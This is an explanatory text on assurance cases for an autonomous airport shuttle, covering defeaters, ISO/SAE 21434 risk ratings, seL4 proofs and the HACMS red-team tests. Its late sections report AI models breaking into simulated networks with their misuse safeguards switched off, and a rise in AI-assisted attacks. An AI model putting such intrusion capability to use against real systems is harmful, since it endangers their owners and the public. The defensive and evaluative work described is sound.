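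### Claims, evidence and reasons to doubt

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety engineers began writing arguments to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe. Engineers now write such cases for railways, nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military systems.

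A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "only the control room can order the shuttle to move off". Evidence is a record of something people did or observed, such as an outside team's report that the shuttle ignored 40 kinds of false order. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why those 40 kinds cover every way an order can reach the shuttle. An assumption is something the argument depends on but does not establish, such as that the team tested the same software the airport will use. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write down each assumption as a separate claim with its own evidence.

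A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a second team got the shuttle to obey a false order, its report would rebut the manufacturer's claim. If the airport learned that the first team had worked for only an afternoon, that would undercut the claim. The shuttle might still be secure, but the first report would no longer be much reason to think so.

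*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a strict method, Assurance 2.0, which counts a claim as unsupported while it, or any claim it depends on, has an unanswered defeater. One open question about the radio link would therefore leave the claim "this shuttle is safe to carry passengers" unsupported. The engineers must either refute the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

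### A safety case with attackers added

In a 2013 paper, Netkachova, Bloomfield and Robert Stroud outlined an ordinary safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. They then examined how each claim would change if someone might attack the device. The table applies their main claims to the shuttle.

| Claim in the ordinary case | What it means for the shuttle | What attackers add |
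|---|---|---|
| The device in use works safely | It carries passengers without hurting anyone | A stated threat model, and new claims that the shuttle keeps secrets and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
| It will go on doing so | It copes with worn parts and new road markings | Deliberate attacks, by people whose abilities improve |
| Its settings and its users' training are adequate | The map is right, and operators know how to stop it | Limits on who can change the settings, and security training |
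| The supplier delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one | The airport receives the model that engineers tested | Tampering between the factory and the airport |
| The evaluated device has the right properties, and its makers have dealt with its hazards | It brakes in time, even if one part fails | Flaws that only an attacker would trigger, and falsified test results |

Engineers often leave their assumptions about a device's surroundings unstated. This does little harm when everyone understands the conditions in the same way, as with rain, but people can have very different attackers in mind. In a later paper with two colleagues at the consultancy Adelard, Netkachova and Bloomfield grade attackers from A to E. Level A attackers have no access to the system and run programs that others wrote. Level B attackers have physical access but no security training, like an engineer who can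 plug in a maintenance console. Level C attackers have basic security knowledge, standard tools and public information. Level D attackers are experts who can customise tools, practise on similar equipment and influence knowledgeable insiders. Level E attackers can also invent new equipment and coordinate several attacks.

With such a scale, the manufacturer can make a claim precise enough to test. The airport might accept resistance up to level C for attacks that could only strand one shuttle, and demand level E for attacks that could take over all 10,000. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher assumed expert attackers when they analysed a self-driving test vehicle in *Impact of security on safety*, because once a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one and practise on it.

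The claim about the future becomes harder to support because protections weaken as attackers improve. Netkachova and Bloomfield give the example of hash functions used in digital signatures, where researchers have broken several that engineers once considered strong. They also cite the principle that a system's security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. Secure boot is hard to reconcile with this principle because its first program is in memory that nobody can rewrite. If someone breaks the hash function in that program when the shuttle is eight years old, the manufacturer may have to replace a chip in every vehicle.

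In an ordinary case, the claim that the supplier delivers an equivalent device mostly concerns small design changes and factory mistakes. When attackers are considered, the claim must also cover tampering, which attestation can help detect. Netkachova and Bloomfield also suggest testing the devices that actually arrive, and buying anonymously or at random so that suppliers do not know where each device is going. An airport would struggle to buy ten shuttles anonymously, but it could buy spare parts that way.

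Evidence can be false too. A compromised testing tool might leave flaws out of its report, or an employee might delete a failed test. Netkachova and Bloomfield want the case to include an explicit claim that its evidence is trustworthy. Engineers may need to divide that claim among the organisations that supplied the evidence. The safety manager could ask the outside team to send its report straight to her, so that she wouldn't have to assume that nobody at the manufacturer had edited it.

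### Two teams, one argument

Safety and security engineers still have to write such a case together. In March 2025, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a non-profit association for system safety practitioners, published guidance on structuring a joint safety and security argument. The guidance extends a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology and uses the framework described in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019).

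Johnson and Kelly argue against merging the two jobs into a single process. Security teams are often small, so their members could not attend every meeting this would require. The two professions also start from different assumptions. Safety engineers value openness and usually assume a well-meaning operator, while security engineers may treat secrecy as a legitimate protection. Under the framework, the teams therefore stay separate but exchange information at agreed "synchronisation points". At the shuttle's manufacturer, one such point might come before the design of the emergency stop is final, so that the security team can propose a login and the safety team can object while changes are still easy to make.

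This works only if each team recognises what the other needs to know. A safety engineer who does not know that satellite time can be falsified may not mention that the braking software relies on it. A finding can also belong to a team that did not take part in the analysis. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes a trial in which a supplier used a software tool to analyse safety, security and human factors together for a small program that tracks a military drone's deliveries. One resulting requirement, that the drone should detect GPS spoofing, was sensible but outside the program's scope. Dstl recommends passing such requirements to whoever can act on them, because they may otherwise be lost.

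The club's guidance is incomplete. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the group was still working in 2025 on how to evaluate risks that involve both safety and security, and had paused its work on shared terminology. Joint cases are spreading beyond vehicles and industrial plants. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) gives makers of medical devices guidance on assurance cases for safety and security.

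### From an asset to a risk value

The shuttle's manufacturer could list hundreds of possible attacks and has to decide which to deal with first. Carmakers do this with threat analysis and risk assessment, a procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, explain the procedure with the standard's headlamp example. An intruder takes over the car's navigation unit through Bluetooth and sends a false order to switch off the headlamp, and the car hits a tree in the dark. The impact rating is severe and the feasibility rating is medium, which gives a risk value of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

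The next table shows the same steps for the command that applies the shuttle's brakes. The ratings are illustrative and do not describe a real vehicle.

| Step | What the engineers do | The shuttle's braking command |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Choose something to protect and the property it must keep | The command from the driving computer to the brakes, which must keep its integrity |
| Damage scenario | Describe the harm to road users | The shuttle fails to brake and hits a pedestrian at a crossing |
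| Threat scenario | Describe what could cause that harm | A false command overrides the genuine one |
| Impact | Rate the harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe | Severe |
| Attack path | List the actions an attacker would take | Take over the radio unit, reach the internal network from there, and send false commands |
| Attack feasibility | Rate the path as very low, low, medium or high | Medium |
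| Risk value | Combine impact and feasibility | 4 |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Reduce it by making the brakes check who sent each command |

Engineers rate how an attack may affect safety, money, operation or privacy, regardless of how clever the attack is. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, while a negligible impact always gives 1. The manufacturer could avoid the risk by removing the radio link, or share it with an insurer. If it shares the risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it has to record its reasons.

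The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but it gives three example methods. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes one that adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack, so a total of up to 13 is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

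### A short case for the brakes

Suppose the manufacturer treats the risk by adding an authentication code to every braking command. The driving computer calculates the code with a secret key, and the brakes, which hold the same key, ignore any command whose code is wrong. A short assurance case for this measure could have five parts:

- Claim: an intruder who has taken over the radio unit cannot make the brakes act on a false command.
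- Argument: the brakes ignore commands without a valid code, and only the driving computer and the brakes hold the key needed to calculate one.
- Evidence: an outside team controlled the radio unit for three weeks and sent false commands, all of which the brakes ignored.
- Assumption: the shuttle at the terminal has the same software as the one the team tested.
- Defeater: the manufacturer may have put the same key in all 10,000 shuttles.

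If the shuttles shared a key, an attacker could buy one shuttle, or a spare braking unit, and take as long as needed to extract the key in private. The key would then work on every other shuttle. The outside team's report would still be accurate, because the team did not have the key. The scores below, again illustrative, show how much the defeater matters.

| What an attacker needs | No code | Code with an unknown key | Shared key that somebody has published |
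|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month (4) | Up to six months (17) | Up to a day (0) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Inside knowledge | Restricted (3) | Restricted (3) | Public (0) |
| Opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) |
| Total | 18 | 31 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 | 5 |

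The shuttle with a published key looks easier to attack than the one with no code because the last column describes someone who copies a finished attack, while the other two describe someone who has to develop one. A copier would find the shuttle with no code just as easy to attack. The code has given the manufacturer time, but the whole fleet loses its protection once one person extracts the key.

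The manufacturer can answer the defeater by giving each shuttle its own key and providing evidence that it did so, such as factory records and checks on a sample of delivered vehicles. An attacker who extracted one shuttle's key could then forge commands only to that shuttle.

Even then, the claim covers only forged commands. If an attacker misleads the driving computer with false data, it will send a wrong command with a valid code. Bloomfield and colleagues found this kind of weakness in their test vehicle, where falsified data sent to the planning software could make the car hit obstacles that its lidar had detected. That threat needs its own row in the risk assessment and its own part of the case.

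### When safety and security conflict

A security measure can make a machine more dangerous. Suppose an operator has to spend five seconds typing a password before stopping a shuttle remotely. At 20 kilometres an hour, the shuttle travels about 28 metres in that time. A better rule might let any operator who is already logged in stop a shuttle with one press but require another check to start it again.

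However, stopping is not always safe. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an attacker who could trigger the emergency brake might do so in the middle of a junction, so engineers cannot simply design a machine to stop whenever there is doubt.

Whether safety or security should take priority can also change with circumstances. Netkachova and Bloomfield say that security rules should dominate when the threat is high, for example by restricting access to a device. The safety analysis then has to show that the extra work for staff is acceptably safe. When safety is more urgent, staff may relax a security rule if something else deals with the threat in the meantime. In their view, the hardest situations are those in which both are urgent, and these may call for a manual override. For example, if a shuttle caught fire during a suspected hijacking, the passengers would need to get out even if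 the security rules kept the doors locked.

Throughout the shuttle's service life, each security patch changes the software, so earlier safety tests may no longer apply. Johnson and Kelly warn that several major patches may come out in less time than it takes to repeat the safety analysis. If the analysis took three months and the manufacturer released a patch every month, the shuttle would never run fully analysed software without a known flaw. The airport would have to choose between a flaw that attackers may know about and an update that could contain a new braking fault.

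Netkachova and Bloomfield suggest installing updates in stages, so that a bad one does not affect every device at once. The airport could update two shuttles and watch them for a week, although the other shuttles would keep the flaw until then. The manufacturer could also separate the radio software from the braking software so that a change to one cannot affect the other. It would then need to repeat only part of the safety analysis after a radio patch, provided it had evidence that the separation worked.

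The assurance case itself is another source of conflict. Regulators and safety engineers want a clear account of how a system could fail and what prevents it, but Johnson and Kelly note that such an account would also show an attacker how to make the system fail. Keeping it secret would also keep it from independent experts who might find its mistakes. A manufacturer could give reviewers the full case in confidence and publish a summary, but passengers would then have to rely on the reviewers.

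### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for evidence in its favour than against it. Reviewers can only partly correct this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that the developer normally reviews its own case before a certification authority decides whether to accept it. Reviewers mostly work by hand, and a case can run to hundreds of pages. Bloomfield and Rushby add that external reviewers are typically involved only occasionally, mostly near the end.

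Assurance 2.0 is their attempt to build the search for mistakes into the writing of the case. For each piece of evidence, engineers consider how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is:

support = (*P*(evidence if true) − *P*(evidence if false)) / (*P*(evidence if true) + *P*(evidence if false))

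The measure of support ranges from −1 to 1, and evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores zero. For the claim that an expert cannot hijack the shuttle, two years without a hijacking might have a probability of 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false, since few people try. That gives a support of 0.01/1.97, or about 0.005. An outside team's failure to get in might have a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false, which gives 0.65/1.25, or 0.52. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high", but even rough ratings would show the difference between these two pieces of evidence.

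They also want the smaller claims in a case to guarantee the larger one, not merely suggest it. Claims that the brakes, steering and doors each resist attack do not guarantee that the shuttle does, unless someone also shows that no other part matters. They also propose a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

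By their standard, people are justified in believing a case when they have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The last condition is hard to check. A team that never thought of shared keys would have considered its case for the brakes complete. Actively searching for defeaters makes such an oversight less likely, but the team cannot tell from its own list of doubts which ones it has missed.

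Quantifying confidence does not solve this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports how many of the identified defeaters engineers have resolved, such as 19 out of 20. The method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the unresolved one might be the shared key. Multiplying probabilities can also give discouraging results. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and engineers are 95% confident in each, their confidence that all 20 are true is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

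Good records at least let other people check which doubts the engineers considered. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently, which makes it easier to mislead an auditor. They propose a standard card that records who raised a doubt, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team handled it. Their two case studies show that engineers can fill in the cards, but not that the cards reduce bias.

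### Attacks without known odds

Critics also object that nobody can estimate how likely an attack is, so any calculation of risk is partly guesswork. Johnson and Kelly largely agree, reporting that likelihood is harder to estimate for threats than for accidents and that this uncertainty has made it impossible to express risk as a single meaningful number.

ISO/SAE 21434 partly avoids the problem by having engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of how often it will happen. They can investigate feasibility by attempting the attack themselves, but they cannot find out what a stranger plans to do. The ratings still depend heavily on judgement. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attack using their own method, based on a public catalogue of attacks, and got a risk value of 3 instead of the standard's 4.

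Breier and Hou found much larger differences when they used the same points method to rate one laboratory attack on a vehicle's electronics for several attackers. The attack scored 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it. For people who follow a published method, it scored 21 for a stranger with brief access to the car (low), 15 for a workshop employee (medium) and 11 for the car's owner (high). If the impact were major, the risk value for the same hardware could be anything from 1 to 4. The standard's other two methods avoid this variation but have a worse defect, because they rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low, even if the manufacturer left a debugging port open.

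Breier and Hou treat each rating as a claim that needs evidence. They argue that engineers should give a component no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. Engineers should also assume that the attacker is copying a known method, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods become public in that time. Testing every component against every attack would be very expensive, so Breier and Hou demand test results mainly where the impact is at least major and the attack could spread to other vehicles or defeat a protection that others depend on. Cheaper checks may catch many of the other weaknesses, since seven of the ten published attacks they examined used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four involved an attack on a cryptographic calculation.

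The safety manager can use the risk values to decide what the manufacturer should fix first. She cannot use them as probabilities, because a risk value of 4 does not mean twice the danger of a 2, and nobody can convert either into hijackings per million rides. She should separately ask how many vehicles each attack could affect, because an attack on a single shuttle and an attack on all 10,000 can receive the same risk value. In the standard's example, one car hitting one tree already receives the highest impact rating, severe.

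## How much testing and formal proof can show

The main evidence in the short case for the brakes was that an outside team sent false commands for three weeks and the brakes ignored them all. This was a penetration test, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. If the team gets in, it has proved that the shuttle has a flaw, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret because it depends on the team's time, skill and knowledge.

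Suppose the shuttle has 20 exploitable flaws and the team has an even chance of finding each one. The team will find about ten, the manufacturer will repair those, and about ten will remain. The chance of finding all 20 is roughly one in a million. The manufacturer could still truthfully announce that it had fixed every flaw the testers found.

Longer tests find more flaws, but nobody can test every possible input. A radio message of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

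A formal proof covers every input at once by reasoning about the program. For example, a small program might pass a requested speed to the shuttle's motors, but pass on 20 kilometres an hour if the request is higher than that. Proving that the output never exceeds 20 takes only two cases. If the request is 20 or less, the output equals the request, so it is at most 20. If the request is higher, the output is exactly 20. Proofs about real software have far more steps, and a computer checks each of them.

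The same program shows that a valid proof can still allow unsafe behaviour. If negative numbers make the shuttle reverse, a request for −60 passes through unchanged, because −60 is less than 20. The shuttle would then reverse at 60 kilometres an hour without contradicting the proof. The writer of the specification, the statement of what the program must do, forgot about reversing. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

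### What researchers proved about seL4

The research group Trustworthy Systems produced the best-known proof about an operating system, which concerns its kernel, seL4. A kernel is the central program of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and devices, so anyone who takes over the kernel can take over everything that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers kept it as small as they could. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. By microkerneldude's rule of thumb, ordinary software of that size would contain between 10 and 50 faults.

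In 2009, the researchers completed a proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. The proof rules out whole classes of flaw, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and gives an attacker a way in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the work at two person-years to design and write the kernel and another 11 to prove it correct. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code.

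For some processors, automatic tools also verify that the kernel's machine code matches its C code. This largely addresses Thompson's worry about compilers, because a backdoor that a compiler added to the kernel would make the two differ. The tools are programs too and could be subverted, but an attacker would have to subvert both them and the compiler.

Further proofs concern isolation. seL4 controls access with capabilities. Each capability refers to one object, such as a block of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes proofs that no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy allows, and that no program can change data unless the policy permits it. Another proof rules out reading other programs' data without permission.

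The shuttle's departures screen and braking software could then share a computer. Even if an intruder exploited flaws in the screen's software and took full control of it, they could not use it to alter the braking software. Engineers would not have to find those flaws first, but would have to set up the access policy correctly.

These results do not hold for every version of seL4. Engineers have found defects in mature versions that lack the proofs, such as those that run on several processor cores. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that inappropriate claims about the kernel could have serious consequences in real systems. An airport told that its shuttle "runs on seL4" should ask which version it uses, on which processor, and which proofs apply to it.

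### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, lists the assumptions behind the proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The table gives the main ones, with examples of how each could fail on the shuttle. The last row comes from a related page by the foundation, *seL4 Proofs*.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the shuttle |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it | A technician fits an altered chip |
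| Some low-level code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct | A mistake affects how the processor enters or leaves the kernel |
| That code manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | The processor uses an outdated record of who may access what |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel in the right initial state | The kernel starts with the wrong settings |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty camera chip overwrites part of the kernel |
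| Secrets do not leak through timing (for the confidentiality proof only) | An intruder works out a key from how long a calculation takes |
| The specification captures what users expect | The kernel correctly enforces a rule that nobody intended |

The Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code.

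The Foundation is describing its own product, but outsiders found a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Fisher and colleagues report that the programming languages researcher John Regehr and his collaborators found 325 bugs by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert were in a part the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler. Testers who have a proof can therefore spend most of their time on its assumptions.

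### Attackers on board a helicopter

DARPA, the American defence research agency, investigated whether such proofs could protect a whole vehicle. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired a red team of professional penetration testers and gave them the source code and design documents. At first, the programme considered only remote attacks, because one person can carry them out on many vehicles at once.

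The red team first had six weeks to attack the original vehicles. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune.

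The helicopter has a flight computer and a mission computer, which handles the camera and communicates with the ground. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into isolated partitions. They left the camera software on an ordinary Linux system in one partition and expected it to have flaws. They rewrote much of the more critical software in a language that prevents common memory errors, and made the mission computer check that commands came from an authorised operator.

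The red team then had another six weeks and could not break in remotely. The researchers also gave it full administrator access to the Linux partition, to simulate a break-in there. With that access, it destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in flight, but it could not get out of the partition or interfere with how either aircraft flew.

In February 2017, the helicopter came under attack during a flight in Arizona with a safety pilot on board (DARPA's account mentions two pilots). One attack came from a USB device of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in, and the other from altered camera software meant to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft still operated safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

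This test was better than most because the attackers were given a foothold. Ordinary penetration testers may spend all their time on the outer defences and learn nothing about what happens once those fail. The proofs gave the researchers reason to expect that the attackers would still fail if they had more than six weeks. The test could also expose mistakes in the settings and assumptions that the proofs did not cover.

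However, the engineers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the proofs contributed to the improvement. Isolation on a carefully written but unproved kernel might have stopped the same red team. The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was also partly informal. DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but that guarantee depends on the assumptions in the table.

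The guarantees did not cover some attacks. An attacker could still jam the radio, and Cofer and colleagues concede they have no straightforward remedy for someone who steals an authorised operator's identity.

### Correct software with a false picture

At worst, attackers in the camera partition could send false data to the software that managed the mission. That software checked the data it received, but such checks work best against malformed or impossible data. A spoofed satellite position two metres from the true one is correctly formatted and plausible, and seL4 will deliver it unaltered to the planner. This would not contradict any theorem about seL4, because the theorems cover who can change data inside the computer, not whether the data are accurate.

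Learned components pose a different problem because nobody knows how to write a full specification for them. Fisher and colleagues remark that even a microkernel's correct behaviour cannot be defined concisely, although a microkernel deals only with objects inside a computer. A proof that the shuttle's model recognises pedestrians would need a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, including one in a hooded coat half hidden by a luggage trolley. Topcu and colleagues identify the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Like attestation, a proof that the computer runs the model exactly as trained would not reveal poisoned training data.

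Isolation at least limits how many components have to be right. In microkerneldude's example, a simple pacemaker needs only a few hundred lines of code to control the heartbeat, but the radio that lets doctors adjust it can bring the total to hundreds of thousands. Designers should assume that an attacker will take over the radio software, and should isolate it so that it can't interfere with the heartbeat control. Isolation works less well for the shuttle's pedestrian model, because the planner needs the model's output to drive.

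A runtime monitor is a small program that watches a system while it operates and overrides it when it breaks a simple rule. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers added a monitor that kept each aircraft inside a permitted area, regardless of the other software's commands. They proved the monitor's code correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering.

The shuttle could have a monitor that brakes whenever the lidar detects an object within stopping distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration, the rule is:

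stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour (5.6 metres a second), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, needs about 6.3 metres to stop. A monitor that applies a braking rule based on this distance does not need to determine whether an object is a child or a suitcase, so engineers can specify the rule and prove that the code follows it.

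The rule still depends on accurate measurements, so someone who spoofs the lidar could defeat it. A monitor that relies on a spoofed satellite receiver would likewise keep an aircraft inside the wrong area. The monitor is therefore better designed with a sensor that the planner does not use, so that one false signal cannot affect both.

### The cost of proof

Formal verification has spread slowly since HACMS. In 2025, DARPA was working with the US Air Force to bring it to the MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the US Army has used it on a light off-road vehicle, as its *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* describes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* quotes the argument that a "slightly higher investment" of time at the start almost eliminates debugging later. "Slightly" is hard to accept for seL4, which took more than five times as long to prove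 as to write, but it is more plausible for a manufacturer that reuses a kernel somebody else has proved, as Boeing did. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal proof, did most of the work on the helicopter.

AI could reduce the work of writing new proofs. The seL4 Foundation observes that people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them. Since the checker examines every step, a proof by an AI deserves as much confidence as one by a person. Somebody still has to read the specification, especially if an AI wrote that too, because the checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification contains an error, such as the wrong speed limit.

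### How evidence ages

A valid proof stays valid as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same. Cleverer attackers will not find a buffer overflow in code that provably has none, though they may find a way around an assumption. If the manufacturer changes the code, a computer can replay the old proof and show engineers which parts of it need work. The result of a penetration test goes out of date even if nobody changes the shuttle, because it depends on what attackers could do at the time.

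AI quickly became better at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. It distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

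The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than in an average period of 2025, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase could be partly due to greater effort. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

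Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that such models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, at least 17 times as fast. At that rate, an outside team's three weeks of work on the shuttle would take little more than a day. This is one company's estimate about its own software, and physically testing a vehicle also takes time. Still, it suggests that an old report of testers failing to break in after three weeks may now be weak evidence that a system is secure.

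Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a clearer example. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the target was not a vehicle. But an owner who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail and wrongly believed the network was secure.

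Risk ratings become outdated in the same way. The shuttle's braking command, sent without an authentication code, scored 18 points for attack difficulty, partly because the attack needed an expert and up to a month. If an AI tool lets a merely proficient attacker do it in a day, the score falls to 11, even though the shuttle hasn't changed. Feasibility then rises from medium to high, and the risk value from 4 to 5.

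*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) dates the rise to September and adds that the attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new. They had adapted red-team tools, which search exhaustively with little effort and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A control room whose staff share one login may have been safe for years only because nobody had looked. The tools are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

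### Defenders with the same tools

The shuttle's manufacturer can use AI too, with the advantage that it owns the source code and can start before it sells any vehicles. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. If defenders keep removing flaws faster than programmers add them, attackers will eventually have fewer to find. The curl library may be an early example, since its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found so little.

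For now, attackers may benefit more from AI than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can fail with little consequence, but an automated defence that wrongly shuts down a shuttle's brakes could kill someone.

Vehicles also remain vulnerable to a known flaw until the repair reaches them. Repeating the safety analysis can delay a shuttle's update, and meanwhile attackers can use the published repair to work out what was wrong with the old version. If Linux fixes continued at October's rate, a shuttle radio unit that waited three months for an update would miss more than 3,000 of them. Many would not apply to the shuttle, but someone would have to check which ones did. Isolation proofs could shorten the delay by giving evidence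 that a change to the radio software cannot affect the brakes.

The safety manager should therefore ask when a penetration test took place, which tools the team used and how much access it had. If the test predates current AI models, she should have it repeated, even if the shuttle's software has not changed.

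## Certification and law: approval by a regulator

Almost everyone who depends on a cyber-physical system relies on someone else to vouch for it. A passenger cannot test the system herself, because she would need the source code, a laboratory and several weeks, and the manufacturer has good reasons not to show its software to strangers. The safety manager can have an old penetration test repeated, but even the manager has to take the manufacturer's word about its factory and suppliers.

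Trust of this kind can still be justified. People reasonably take a medicine without reading the clinical trials, because they have grounds to think that a competent regulator has read them. To justify a passenger's trust in the shuttle in the same way, a certificate would have to show that:

- skilled people with no stake in the sale examined the shuttle;
- it resisted the attackers in a reasonable threat model;
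- the shuttle at the terminal matches the one they examined;
- the result still holds today, and somebody will act if it stops holding.

### The audit of the manufacturer

Road vehicles have one of the most detailed approval systems. In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of vehicle until a government authority has approved it. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* explains that UN Regulation 155, which adds cybersecurity requirements to this approval, has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since 7 July 2024. The regulation has applied to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

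*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), first requires an audit of the manufacturer. The manufacturer must have a "cyber security management system", which is a set of procedures and responsibilities. It must show the authority how its staff identify and deal with risks, test vehicles, manage suppliers and watch for attacks. These procedures must cover each type of vehicle from development until the last one is off the road.

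If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can check the company again at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. If a small firm makes the shuttle's radio unit, the authority may know that firm's work only through the manufacturer's paperwork.

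### The evidence for one type of vehicle

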